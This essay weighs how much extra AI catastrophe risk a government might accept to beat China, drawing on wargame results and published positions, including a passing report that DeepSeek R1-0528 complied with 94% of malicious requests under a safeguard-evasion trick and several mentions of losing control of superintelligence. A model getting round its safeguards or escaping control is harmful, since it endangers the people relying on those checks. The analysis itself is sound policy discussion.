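*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the race to build advanced AI, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. Each turn, every team chose its policies and divided its research effort without knowing what the others had chosen. The facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice. The teams were working towards "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game, and a final dice roll helped determine whether it was safe.

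The team in second place often attacked the leader, usually through hacking and occasionally with nuclear weapons, to stop it from deploying its AI. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or build the AI together, at least one of them often cheated. No team delayed its final deployment because of immediate safety fears, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that the winner of a real race would use its lead to work on safety.

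The three facilitators also changed their minds. They live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but over the years they grew more accepting of a Chinese win, especially when the two sides had agreed that Western states would keep their autonomy. They judged that outcome far better than a global catastrophe. They had noticed that players on the Chinese team tended to take safety seriously, so the AI was often relatively safe in the games China won. They also thought a country would be less likely to start a war over a rival's AI if it knew it could keep its own system of government.

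An agreement on autonomy raises the value of a China-led future in the break-even calculation. If that value rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the acceptable extra risk would fall from 9.9 points to 5. But the agreement would have to survive after one side had won. Few Western governments would rely on China's word alone after what happened in Hong Kong, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that they don't know how to stop the winner from breaking the agreement. They suggest building the promise into the AI itself, which would require each country to let the other inspect its most secret technology.

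The study is weak evidence about the real world. The same three people designed the game, ran it, decided the results of the players' actions and wrote the paper, as they acknowledge. They also swapped lessons between games, so their three opinions aren't independent. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied largely on memory. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common.

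The evidence about China's behaviour is weaker still. Most of the players seem to have been Western, and the facilitators noticed that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. If a student in Cambridge plays Xi as a cautious statesman, that isn't evidence that Xi is one. The game also made it easier for China to nationalise its companies, so part of China's success came from the rules.

The facilitators' conclusion also leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a government should accept a somewhat greater chance of disaster for a somewhat better chance of leading. Most people would prefer a Chinese lead with Western autonomy to the end of civilisation, but few real decisions are between those two outcomes. The games are more useful as a warning about how races go wrong than as a measure of how much risk to accept.

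### Where the published positions fall

None of the main published positions includes a number for the risk worth accepting. We can still place each one roughly on the scale, based on its assumptions about how much the two futures differ and what effects racing would have.

Anthropic assumes that a China-led future would be much worse than a US-led one, and describes the CCP leading in AI as among the greatest threats to a successful transition. It also assumes no trade-off between racing and safety, because it thinks a big American lead would make safety easier. On those assumptions, racing to widen the lead is right on every row of the table, even the one where a China-led future is worth 0.8. The case for racing therefore depends more on whether a lead improves safety than on how bad the CCP is.

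To support its view, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cites a government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that Chinese developers guard less carefully against misuse, but little evidence about whether they would lose control of a superintelligence, which no test can yet measure. Anthropic favours safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. Such talks could be hard to combine with export controls, since Chinese officials may not trust safety advice from people trying to keep them behind.

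OscarD reaches a similar policy through different reasoning. He expects a CCP future to be fairly pleasant but to lose most of the possible value. If "most" means more than half, and a US-led future would capture nearly all of it, his view would justify more than five points of extra risk in the example. He doesn't call for accepting that risk, because he too thinks an American lead would improve the chances of solving alignment. He supports keeping advanced chips from China and persuading the US government to take AI more seriously. Since China might lead anyway, he would also like more people there to work on AI safety and new moral ideas, which would help whichever country won.

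The June 2026 LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* rates the two futures as close in value. Its author would probably still prefer an American victory, as a citizen of a US ally, but wishes people would stop using the race to justify anything. If a China-led future were worth 0.95, the example would allow less than half a percentage point of extra risk.

The post also argues that China might be better at keeping AI under control, because a party obsessed with staying in power would see a superintelligence as a rival. Its evidence that Beijing is willing to slow down is that Beijing turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, and that it publicised court rulings against replacing workers with AI. But neither decision had much to do with rogue AI, and Beijing may simply have refused the chips to help Chinese chipmakers. The post does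 acknowledge that officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl.

If the argument were right, it could reverse the ranking. Suppose the chance of losing control were 10% under an American lead and 6% under a Chinese one. Counting loss of control as 0, a US-led future worth 1 would have an expected value of 0.9, and a China-led one would match it if it were worth about 0.96. A four-point difference in safety would therefore favour China only for someone who already thinks the two futures would be nearly equal in value.

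Rendall and colleagues do not say how much worse a China-led future would be, though they call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable. Their argument depends on the other terms. They think racing could add much risk for very little gain, since China doesn't seem to be racing towards superintelligence and an American sprint could provoke it to start. In that case Δ might be close to zero or even negative, and no gap between the two futures would make the race worthwhile.

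Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Schmidt and Wang have both argued for American leadership in AI, so the worry isn't limited to people who oppose competition with China. In the example, adding ten percentage points of risk makes sense only if a China-led future would be worth less than a tenth as much as a US-led one.

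Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's plan partly because of what the winner might do. He wants the United States to build a healthy lead and then use some of it to work on safety. They reply that this requires China not to attack first and Washington to care about alignment, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. However, they don't prove that a race would add more risk than it is worth. If China were already racing in secret, American restraint would improve safety less and give up more of the lead.

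They prefer measures that would help even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American researchers could likewise publish methods for aligning AI, since no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The researchers would have to choose carefully which methods to publish, because some also make AI more useful.

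This would reduce *p*, the risk that exists without a race. If a China-led future is worth 0.8, halving *p* from 10% to 5% would raise the expected value of the future from 0.846 to 0.893. Raising the chance of a US lead by ten percentage points, with no added danger, would raise it only to 0.864. If a China-led future is worth 0.1, raising the chance of a US lead is the better policy, with an expected value of 0.738 compared with 0.694 for halving *p*. The two policies are equally good when a China-led future is worth about 0.52.
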